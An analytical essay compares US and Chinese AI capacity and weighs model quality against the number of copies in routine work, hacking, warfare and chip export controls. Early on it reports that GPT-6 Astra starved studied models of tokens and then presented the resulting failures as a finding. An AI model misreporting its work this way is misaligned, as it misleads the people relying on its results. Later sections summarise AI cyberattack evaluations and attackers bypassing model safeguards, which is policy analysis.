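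In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of these results if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models.

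The best models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Hong and colleagues had dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The model was not good enough to design a more original graphic. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered one.

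*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six newer models. None met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index.

Epoch is a demanding employer and the test is small, so the results can't reveal what share of all work is routine. But tests of other kinds of work also suggest that models can do parts of many jobs without being able to take over the whole job:

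| Work | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | At least as good as a professional's work | 16.1% of projects |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | Every part correct | 53.9% |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Good enough to replace an employee's work | No model met it |

The freelance result, from Claude Fable 5, was up from 2.5% eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The testers also tried to replace their human judges with AI, but the AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. One of GPT-5.5's architecture projects included an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model was flawed, and a judge had to open the file to notice. Such work needs human verifiers, so a country can't expand it just by adding more copies of a model.

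In *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, Epoch AI argues that benchmark tasks are unusually well defined and self-contained, so much higher scores would suggest that people will delegate more of their work to AI, not that AI could do these jobs from start to finish. A worker who delegates to AI can supervise only so many copies, which limits how much a country gains from having more of them.

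The side with weaker models can give them less routine work. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even on Epoch's well-defined tasks. The best open-weight models are Chinese. At the present pace, Chinese models should be able to do many of today's American models' tasks in six to eight months, but by then American models will be able to do harder ones.

### Is China ahead in diffusion?

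The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a country's power depends more on how well it spreads technologies such as electricity and AI (diffusion) than on whether it invents them (Sinica Podcast, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, 2025). In a paper that ChinaTalk quotes, Ding originally found that China was weaker at adopting new technologies than at producing them, so assessments that count only innovations exaggerate its strength. Some people use his idea to draw almost the opposite conclusion, that China can win without the best models.

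In December 2026, Qian objected to claims that China already leads in areas such as diffusion. She argued that people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and examples for the whole picture. Several facts usually cited as evidence of a Chinese lead are open to these objections. The AI Plus targets are ambitions, and the hotline in Liaoning is a single example. About 30% of larger Chinese manufacturers use AI, but that doesn't prove a lead without a comparable figure for the United States.

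There is also direct evidence against a lead. The Wire China's *Chinese AI Makes Its Sales Pitch* (2026) reported in February that adoption in China was still significantly lower, despite the hype about its progress. This finding may be out of date, because China's reported token use has since grown several-fold.

Qian also argues that many supposed Chinese advantages matter little to progress at the frontier. That focus is reasonable because she is mainly asking whether the United States can risk slowing its AI development. But a country can benefit from widespread use of AI even if it never builds the best model. Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire make diffusion central to their account of Chinese strategy, and the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* presents their work as a challenge to the usual American idea of an AI race.

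A factory that needs three years to reorganize around AI may do better to start now with a model that is eight months behind than to start a year later with the best one. This would give China an advantage in routine work if its companies adopt AI sooner than American companies do. The evidence so far shows that adoption is growing rapidly in China, but not that it has overtaken adoption in the United States.

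## Cyber operations and military force

Unlike routine work, cyber operations and war involve an opponent who is trying to make the AI fail and who may be running AI models too.

In an April 2026 argument with Jensen Huang, Patel said that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. Anthropic had just announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Patel asked what China could do with millions of copies of such a model. He cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth of the computing power the United States has. He argued that this shortage makes China reach each dangerous capability later, after American companies have had time to fix their software, and then run fewer copies.

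Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of computing power, of a kind China has in abundance, so China had already passed the threshold for the uses Patel feared. Patel answered that there is no such threshold, because any extra computing power helps an attacker. Huang also hoped that American and Chinese researchers could agree on what not to use AI for. ChinaTalk calls this hope naive, because an earlier understanding on hacking between Presidents Obama and Xi lasted perhaps three months.

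Patel is right only if the harm keeps growing as attackers run more copies of a model, and if a shortage of chips is what stops China from running more. His case for an American head start also depends on defenders using it. Huang's position requires that the harm level off at a number of copies China can already run, and that China have a model good enough to be worth running.

### A network that only the newer models broke into

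The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI reported that two models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

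Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while a typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models received a goal but no hints, and they did original security research to reach it.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. So the result doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended company. These caveats matter less for comparing the models, because Sol failed in a test without active defenders.

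On this network, one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could be worth anywhere from about six copies of Sol to infinitely many. The upper end seems to fit the observed results. But if Sol also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 22%, and Astra's could be as low as 78%. At those rates, about six copies of Sol would match one copy of Astra.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware and found a gap that numbers could often bridge. The success rates come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The last column applies the coverage formula to them:

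| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol attempts needed to match one Astra attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 6.6 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.2 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 2.7 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | unknown |

The true numbers are probably higher, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same targets. Still, Sol could do some of the work at every level where Astra could. Zero Energy may be unusual in requiring many difficult steps in a row, the kind of task on which weaker models fell furthest behind in the earlier sections.

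### What a thousand or a million hackers would cost

AISI's figures also make it possible to put a price on Patel's two numbers. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, so a copy that never stopped would use about 114 million tokens a day and cost about $11 an hour. DeepSeek V4 Pro is far cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that 100 million tokens of simulated hacking cost $1.19 with it. At the same pace, the two models would cost:

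| Copies running all year | Tokens per day | Share of China's reported use in June | Cost per year, GPT-6.2 Astra | Cost per year, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 trillion | 0.02% | $96 million | $0.5 million |
| 1 million | 114 trillion | 23% | $96 billion | $0.5 billion |

Huang is clearly right about a thousand hackers. China has enough chips for that many, and so do many criminal groups with a rented server. A million is different. Even with a cheap model, they would process nearly a quarter as many tokens as the whole of China reported in June, so other users would notice the loss of capacity. More chips would help China here, as Patel argued. (Token totals are only a rough guide to chip use.)

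Human labor doesn't seem to be what limits cyber operations. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* describes a Chinese espionage campaign, uncovered by Anthropic, in which AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work on their own and humans had to step in fewer than seven times. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out by how well they organize their agents rather than by technical skill.

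The espionage campaign used Anthropic's model, which is a problem for Patel's argument. China's chip supply doesn't limit the number of AI hackers if Chinese attackers can use copies of American models running on American chips. But the attackers need to get past the models' safeguards, and the American company can shut down their accounts, as Anthropic did.

A million copies of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $96 billion, close to the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July. That price includes OpenAI's profit margin, but it suggests that a force of a million AI hackers would have to run on weaker models for some time. How dangerous it would be depends on what those models can do.

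### How close Kimi K3 came

In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests. In ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The Last Ones is a simulated break-in with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The ExploitBench scores below are from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

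| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws leading to full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten runs, while the two best US models completed it six and seven times. By the coverage formula, 9 to 11 copies of Kimi K3 would match one copy of a leading US model. That estimate is very uncertain, because one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. Matching seven successes in ten would take almost 500 copies at the low end of that range and two at the high end.

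Nobody knows how many copies of Kimi K3 it would take to gain full control of a target in ExploitBench, or whether any number would be enough. GLM-5.2 hit a similar barrier in The Last Ones, where it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan.

Barriers like these have not lasted long. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten runs. Kimi K3, released in July, could finish it occasionally. More computing power also helps, since AISI found that agents solve harder cyber tasks when allowed to use more tokens. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects open models with hacking ability comparable to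 Astra's during 2027.

Safeguards make the practical gap between the US models and Kimi K3 smaller than the gap in their scores. UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with safeguards disabled, but the public versions have them enabled. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker may therefore get more use out of Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

### Speed and volume against easy targets

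Most attackers don't need to break into a network like Zero Energy. In November 2026 the NCSC reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC judged that the tools let attackers do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't do before.

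The attacks targeted weaknesses such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The article also cites the security company Infrawatch, which counted 8,105 computers running such attack software. The NCSC believes ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

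This is strong evidence for the value of quantity. An attacker who will take any victim has many separate targets, so a cheap model that succeeds against 1% of them is useful if it can try a great many.

It also gives some support to Huang's idea that the harm levels off. Suppose a country has a million organizations, 1% of them have a weakness that a cheap model can exploit, and one copy can check ten organizations a day. A thousand copies check them all in 100 days and find 10,000 victims. A million copies find the same 10,000 in two and a half hours. The extra copies don't add any victims, but almost no organization would have time to hear of the attacks and fix the weakness, whereas many would in 100 days.

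So Patel is right that a million hackers would be worse than a thousand, though in this example not a thousand times worse. Adding copies also helps Chinese attackers less when they target a particular ministry or weapons maker than when they attack whoever happens to be vulnerable.

### Why numbers help attackers and defenders differently

An attacker needs to find only one flaw to get into a network. If a network has 20 flaws and the attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is 88%. If the defender has already fixed 18, that chance falls to 19%. But if the attacker runs enough copies to raise the chance of finding each flaw to 50%, the chance of finding at least one of the remaining two is 75%. The defender therefore has to find almost every flaw, including the hardest ones.

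A defender with the stronger model can use it to find weaknesses in its own systems. AISI asked several frontier models to do this on its research platform. One found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data by combining five steps, and the tokens it used cost less than £150. AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Copies of one model share blind spots, which also helps a defender who searches first. A thorough search with the same model the attacker uses will find most of the flaws the attacker would have found. The defender is still exposed to attackers with a better model and to flaws it found but never fixed.

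Defenders take longer to fix flaws than to find them. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that organizational constraints hold back automated defense more than technical ones do. Defenders have to test each change before deploying it because their agents might shut down a hospital's records system, whereas an attacker's agent can break things without consequences for the attacker. More copies of a defender's agent will find more flaws, but that doesn't help much if the same few people have to approve the repairs.

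The location of the flaw also matters. If one copy finds a flaw in a web browser, the maker can send the repair to every user. One discovery by a strong model protects millions of people, and weaker copies that find the same flaw later add no protection. A badly configured server affects only one organization, so defenders need agents to check each organization separately, and cheap ones are often good enough.

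Attackers face a limit of their own, because failed attempts can give them away. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 10% risk that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the risk of detection after a failure is *c*, the chance that the attacker ever gets in is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*)

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of ever getting in, with a 10% risk of detection |
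|---|---|
| 60% | 94% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 9% |

An attacker running any number of copies of the 5% model can't match a single attempt by the 60% model. The NCSC describes today's agent attacks as noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future tools may be stealthier. Detection therefore favors the stronger model against closely monitored targets. It does little to protect organizations that don't monitor their systems, and a mass attacker can move on to another target.

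### What China's military wants from commercial models

Governments attack networks too, and there is evidence that China's military wants commercial AI for it. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes an examination of the military's purchasing records by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In a July notice, the military specified DeepSeek for a facility where personnel practice on computer systems and requested support with "intelligent attack". In an October 2024 notice, it requested Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network. In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

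These records show what the military wanted to buy, and the committees identified no live operation that used DeepSeek. The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

Chinese military researchers have also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defense (Baptista 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Training their own models this way is probably easier than using the American models directly, because a military can't safely send its secrets to a foreign company's servers but can run its own model on a closed network. There, it can only use models whose weights it has and the chips on site. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers are also adapting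 open models instead of building their own.

The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarizes a broader study by three Georgetown University researchers, which covers thousands of Chinese military procurement requests from three years. The requests include swarms of drones that identify and attack targets together, tools for tracking ships, and systems that help commanders make decisions. Many have short deadlines and small budgets. The researchers see this as a bet that many small improvements will add up, without waiting for a breakthrough. China is making a similar bet on AI adoption in its economy.

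### Lanchester's two laws

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described two kinds of battle in which the quality and size of a force trade off at different rates.

Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units on each side. Let *a* be the quality of side A's units, measured by how many enemy units one of them can destroy per day, and let *b* be the same for side B. In modern combat with aimed fire, every unit can shoot at any enemy unit. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting:

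d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*. Integrating both sides from the start of the battle, when the numbers were *A*<sub>0</sub> and *B*<sub>0</sub>, gives

*a*(*A*<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup> − *A*<sup>2</sup>) = *b*(*B*<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup> − *B*<sup>2</sup>)

The two sides destroy each other completely if *aA*<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup> = *bB*<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>. A side's strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers, and three times as many units offset a ninefold advantage in quality. Numbers are squared because a larger force does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

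The linear law applies when a larger force can't concentrate on a smaller one. In a narrow pass, soldiers fight one against one while the rest wait behind them. It also applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a crowded area contains more units to hit. Losses then depend on both numbers:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB*

Dividing gives *a* d*A* = *b* d*B*, which integrates to *a*(*A*<sub>0</sub> − *A*) = *b*(*B*<sub>0</sub> − *B*). Strength is now quality times numbers, so three times as many units offset only a threefold advantage in quality.

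Which side wins can depend on which law applies. Suppose 100 units fight 300 that are each a quarter as effective. Under the square law, the 300 win with 224 left, but under the linear law, the 100 win with 25 left. A unit four times as effective can substitute for two weaker units under the square law and four under the linear law.

### How well the laws fit real battles

In 1954, Joseph Engel fitted the square law to the 1945 US invasion of Iwo Jima. About 73,000 Americans landed against 21,500 Japanese, and Engel estimated that each defender was about five times as effective as each attacker. Under the square law, having 3.4 times as many troops would have let the Americans overcome a more than elevenfold difference in individual effectiveness. The simple formula predicts that about 54,000 Americans would be left unhurt, and the actual number was about 52,000. But this is a weak test,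 because Engel estimated each side's effectiveness from the same battle and had no daily figures for Japanese losses.

The laws did worse in later tests that had daily figures for both sides. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that neither law fitted two of the largest land battles of the Second World War well, and that neither was consistently better than the other. Johnson and MacKay (2011) found that the square law didn't hold in the Battle of Britain either, although aircraft can concentrate on a target, which should have made it likely to hold.

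The equations leave out terrain, surprise, supply and the decision to retreat, and they assume that quality stays the same throughout a battle. They can help explain why numbers might matter more in one kind of fight than in another, but they can't give a reliable substitution rate between quality and quantity for a future war.

### Drones, planning and intelligence analysis

The square law looks most suitable for armed drones that can fire repeatedly, share what they see and attack any enemy within reach. If AI doubled the effectiveness of 10,000 such drones, that would be equivalent to adding about 4,100 drones under the square law, or 10,000 under the linear law.

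Many drones are used only once, however, and neither law describes them well. Suppose a ship has 60 interceptor missiles and each stops one drone. The ship stops the first 60 drones, and every drone after that gets through. If better software makes the drones so hard to hit that each takes three interceptors to stop, the ship stops only the first 20. One smarter drone then uses up as many interceptors as three ordinary ones, as under the linear law. But the drones are more effective when sent together. If 60 of the smarter drones attacked at once, 40 would get through, while ten attacks by six drones each would fail completely if the ship could reload in between.

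A country's supply of drones depends on factories more than on data centers. Each drone needs a body, a motor and a small chip. A shortage of the large chips that run frontier models would slow the training of drone software, but it wouldn't stop a country from installing the finished software on a million drones.

Lanchester's laws don't apply directly to military planning, because planning staffs don't destroy each other, but a better plan affects the equations indirectly by making every unit more effective. Planning favors the stronger model because an army carries out one plan at a time, so a second staff that writes a worse plan adds nothing. Many copies of a weaker model could propose alternatives and test them in simulations, but simulations are an unreliable test of plans for a war that hasn't happened.

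Intelligence analysis depends partly on how much material can be processed. Suppose analysts have a million satellite images, and 100 show a missile launcher. Running more copies of an AI model gets through the images sooner. But if the model wrongly flags 1% of the empty images, people have to check about 10,000 false alarms to find the launchers. A model that wrongly flags 0.1% produces about 1,000. Extra copies of the weaker model don't fix this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A country could use copies of a cheap model for a first pass and have a stronger model check the flagged images.

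### Why armies still need munitions in quantity

ChinaTalk doubts that even a much better hacking model would change the balance of a war by itself. The first use of a new cyber capability may shock an opponent, but the opponent can then disconnect important systems from outside networks. No later version of Mythos could keep the Strait of Hormuz open. ChinaTalk does think AI has already made a large difference to targeting and logistics, for example in the US air campaign over Iran, but an army with better targeting still needs munitions.

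Suppose AI halves the number of missiles needed to destroy a target, from four to two. A country with 1,000 missiles can then destroy 500 targets instead of 250. An opponent without that AI but with 3,000 missiles can destroy 750. Once the first country has fired its 1,000 missiles, neither the better model nor more copies of it will help until factories make more missiles. ChinaTalk expects this limit to remain until AI can also run the factories, with robots that build other robots.

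## What each answer implies for chip export controls

US export controls can keep China's models weaker by denying China the large clusters needed to train them, or limit the number of copies by denying it chips to run them on. Which control does more depends on the substitution rate *r*, the number of weaker copies that match one stronger copy.

Suppose China is running 1 million copies of its model and a new control takes away 30% of the chips they run on, or enough for 300,000 copies. If *r* is 3, China loses as much work as 100,000 American copies would do. If the work is beyond its model, China loses nothing, because its copies weren't doing any of it. By contrast, delaying China's next model by six months hardly matters for work the current model already does well, but it keeps China from doing harder work for another six months.

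If quality matters most, the important controls are those on large training clusters and on transfers of capability, such as weight theft and distillation. If quantity matters most, controls on chips that are good at inference are just as important, even if those chips are too weak to train a frontier model. Writing for RAND, Heim argues that controls limit China's production capacity more than they limit any single model, which is a reason to control inference chips too.

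Under Davidson and Houlden's formula for AI research, a country would progress about 16% more slowly if it lost a fifth of the chips that run its AI researchers and a fifth of those it uses for experiments.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay within US limits on processing power. It has only about 15% of an H100's processing power, so it is slow at training. But it has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.4), which matters more for inference. Somala and the Institute for Progress both estimate that the H20 is about 20% ahead of the H100 at inference. The United States had already banned sales of the H100 to China.

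In 2025 the Institute for Progress urged the government to stop Nvidia from delivering 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The order would have more than doubled China's stock of the chip. It was equivalent to only about 200,000 H100s by processing power, but 1.5 million by memory speed. A regulator who looked only at processing power would have missed most of what the order added to China's inference capacity.

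The institute also pointed out that the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory sold on its own but not the same memory packaged with a chip. The institute proposed either restricting those packages or adding memory bandwidth to the limits that determine which chips need a license.

The case against exporting the H20 rested partly on quality, because developers also use inference to make stronger models. They do this especially in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the results. American companies now use more than half of their computing power on such methods, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

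The institute thought the order was probably already illegal, because a US rule bans supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. To stay below the limit, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centers. Shortly afterward the government told Nvidia that the exports broke this rule, which stopped the shipments for a time.

However, a limit on cluster size restricts training more effectively than inference. Somala described how Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips in 2023 for models they later abandoned. Many of these chips were in small, separate clusters, which are poor for training a frontier model but can still run one.

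Somala also argued against waiting, because controls need one to two years to take full effect and old chips stay useful for inference longer than for training. Somala expected a chip one generation old to deliver 60% to 70% of the newest chip's inference performance. For agents, that estimate now looks much too high, since Epoch AI's index counts one GB300 as eight H200s. China's older chips can still do the work they did before, but they have fallen further behind new American chips than Somala expected.

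### The H200

The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, with more and faster memory. Under the January 2026 rule, sales to China can't exceed half of sales to American customers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the exporter must also certify, among other things, that the sales won't delay any American order and that the chips won't go to military or intelligence uses.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips, raising China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. That baseline can't be more than about 356,000 H100-equivalents, so it probably covers only a year's domestic production. ChinaTalk's spring estimate for China's whole supply was 2.8 million. Adding 890,000 would have increased that supply by about a third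 and cut the US lead in chips from 5.7-fold to 4.3-fold.

IAPS also estimates that with 100,000 H200s, DeepSeek could serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reports. That is plausible for a chatbot, which most people use for a few minutes at a time, but agents need far more computing power. If each H200 draws 1.5 kilowatts, Artificial Analysis's measurements suggest that those 100,000 chips would run about 700,000 coding agents at once, and all 890,000 would run about 6 million.

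Jensen Huang argues that Chinese developers will keep using American technology if they can buy Nvidia's chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes how well this argument suits Nvidia's business. A better argument for selling the H200 is that it is an old chip. By Epoch's index, 890,000 of them can run about as many agents as 110,000 GB300s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026. The sales would therefore do little to reduce the American lead in running agents, but they would still add a lot to what China could do, which matters more for something like mass hacking of easy targets.

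IAPS replies that nobody can enforce the conditions once the chips are in China. American exporters can't see who uses them or for what. China's military would find imported H200s more useful than chips rented abroad, because it needs chips on site for its closed networks.

So far, Beijing has done more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. It told its AI companies to hold off buying them in order to protect its own chip industry, and Hindustan Times describes the result as an effective block on imports. There is reportedly a large stockpile in Hong Kong, which Beijing could let in gradually if the chip shortage gets worse.

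The companies themselves want the chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where Beijing's block wouldn't stop them. ChinaTalk reports that US officials returned the applications without acting on them.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent the chips that Nvidia couldn't sell them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes cloud companies investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, much of it for Chinese customers on five- to seven-year contracts. The Biden administration had planned some limits on this, but the Trump administration suspended them before they took effect.

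The new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. Officials decide case by case. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some existing providers have until February 17, 2027 to get permission to continue.

ChinaTalk points to two gaps. The rule doesn't yet cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent computing power in Virginia. It also exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see next. The company that runs the two largest sites in Johor gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials read the exemption broadly, ByteDance could keep much of the capacity at those sites.

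Most analysts expect the rule to slow training. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that it would have a major impact on the large training runs behind new flagship models. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that if the company loses all its overseas computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

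ChinaTalk modeled the delay for clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the size that matters for frontier training. It estimated that each 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier computing power by a little over a month as of the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay it by more than five months. Chinese models would probably be delayed less, since their developers can still learn from American models.

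The rule should also slow deployment, but less directly. ChinaTalk notes that the threshold is low enough to catch large inference deployments. Companies that lose rented chips will also have to train on chips at home, which leaves fewer for serving customers, and these were already scarce. Chris McGuire argued in Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that DeepSeek's low prices hardly mattered while it lacked the computing power to serve many customers.

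If the threshold applies to each data center separately, a company could also rent many clusters just below it. These clusters would be useless for training a frontier model but adequate for inference. Replacing all of the roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China rents for frontier work would take nearly 1,600 of them, so this workaround could make the rule less effective but not ineffective.

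The rule's effect depends on enforcement, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain. Chinese companies may find middlemen in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, one consultant told Hindustan Times. But pressure has worked before. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Bloomberg has also reported spare data center capacity in the region, according to Tom's Hardware, which is an early sign that the November rule is having an effect.

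### What distillation changes

Chip controls do less to hold back the quality of China's models if Chinese developers can copy the results of American training through distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains the Institute for Progress's estimate of this effect. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. This ratio compares laboratories, so it can be much higher than the ratio between the two countries' total supplies. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves roughly the lag that Epoch AI observes.

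A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Distillation's 6.5 months therefore equal two doublings, or four times as many chips.

The estimate is sensitive to the computing ratio. If the American laboratories had only eight times as much computing power, the expected lead would be just under 10 months, and distillation would need to explain only about half as much. The institute checked its figure against other evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its own R1 model. In one experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples from a stronger model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But ChinaTalk describes such evidence as scarce. It says the total benefit of following the leader is probably somewhat larger than 6.5 months, because Chinese developers can also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few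 months old.

Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to architectural changes. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, he did so because he believed distillation can keep closing the gap with the leader but will hardly ever let a company overtake it.

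Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. If Anthropic identified the users correctly, this shows copying on a large scale, but not how much the copying improved the companies' models. Chan told the House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations of their own. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* points out that benchmark scores can't separate gains due to distillation from gains due to a laboratory's own innovations.

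If the institute's estimate is about right, distillation changes which disadvantage is larger for China. With costs falling 8.7-fold per year apart from better hardware, and six times as many chips on the American side, the two disadvantages compare as follows:

| | Disadvantage from the lag | Disadvantage from fewer chips | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without distillation (13 months behind) | 10-fold | 6-fold | 60-fold |
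| With distillation (6.5 months behind) | 3.2-fold | 6-fold | 19-fold |

China's shortage of chips is a larger problem than the lower quality of its models, but only because of distillation, and only for work that both countries' models can do. For that work, distillation strengthens the case for controlling inference chips, because a developer can copy a model's abilities through an ordinary internet connection but still needs chips to run the copies.

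American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious accounts, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. It also expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code and many of the model's actions, and a rival can test which code works.

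Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months if the crackdown holds back Chinese models further. A nine-month lag would make the disadvantage from weaker models about 5-fold, nearly as large as the one from having fewer chips. Chan expects the crackdown to affect Chinese developers sooner than the rental rule does, because they use distilled data mostly to refine existing models between flagship releases.

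### Do controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Critics argue that US restrictions on Nvidia's sales to China guarantee customers for Huawei. Some evidence supports this. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. Tencent plans to spend much more on Chinese chips next year, and Alibaba will increasingly train its models on its own chips. UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

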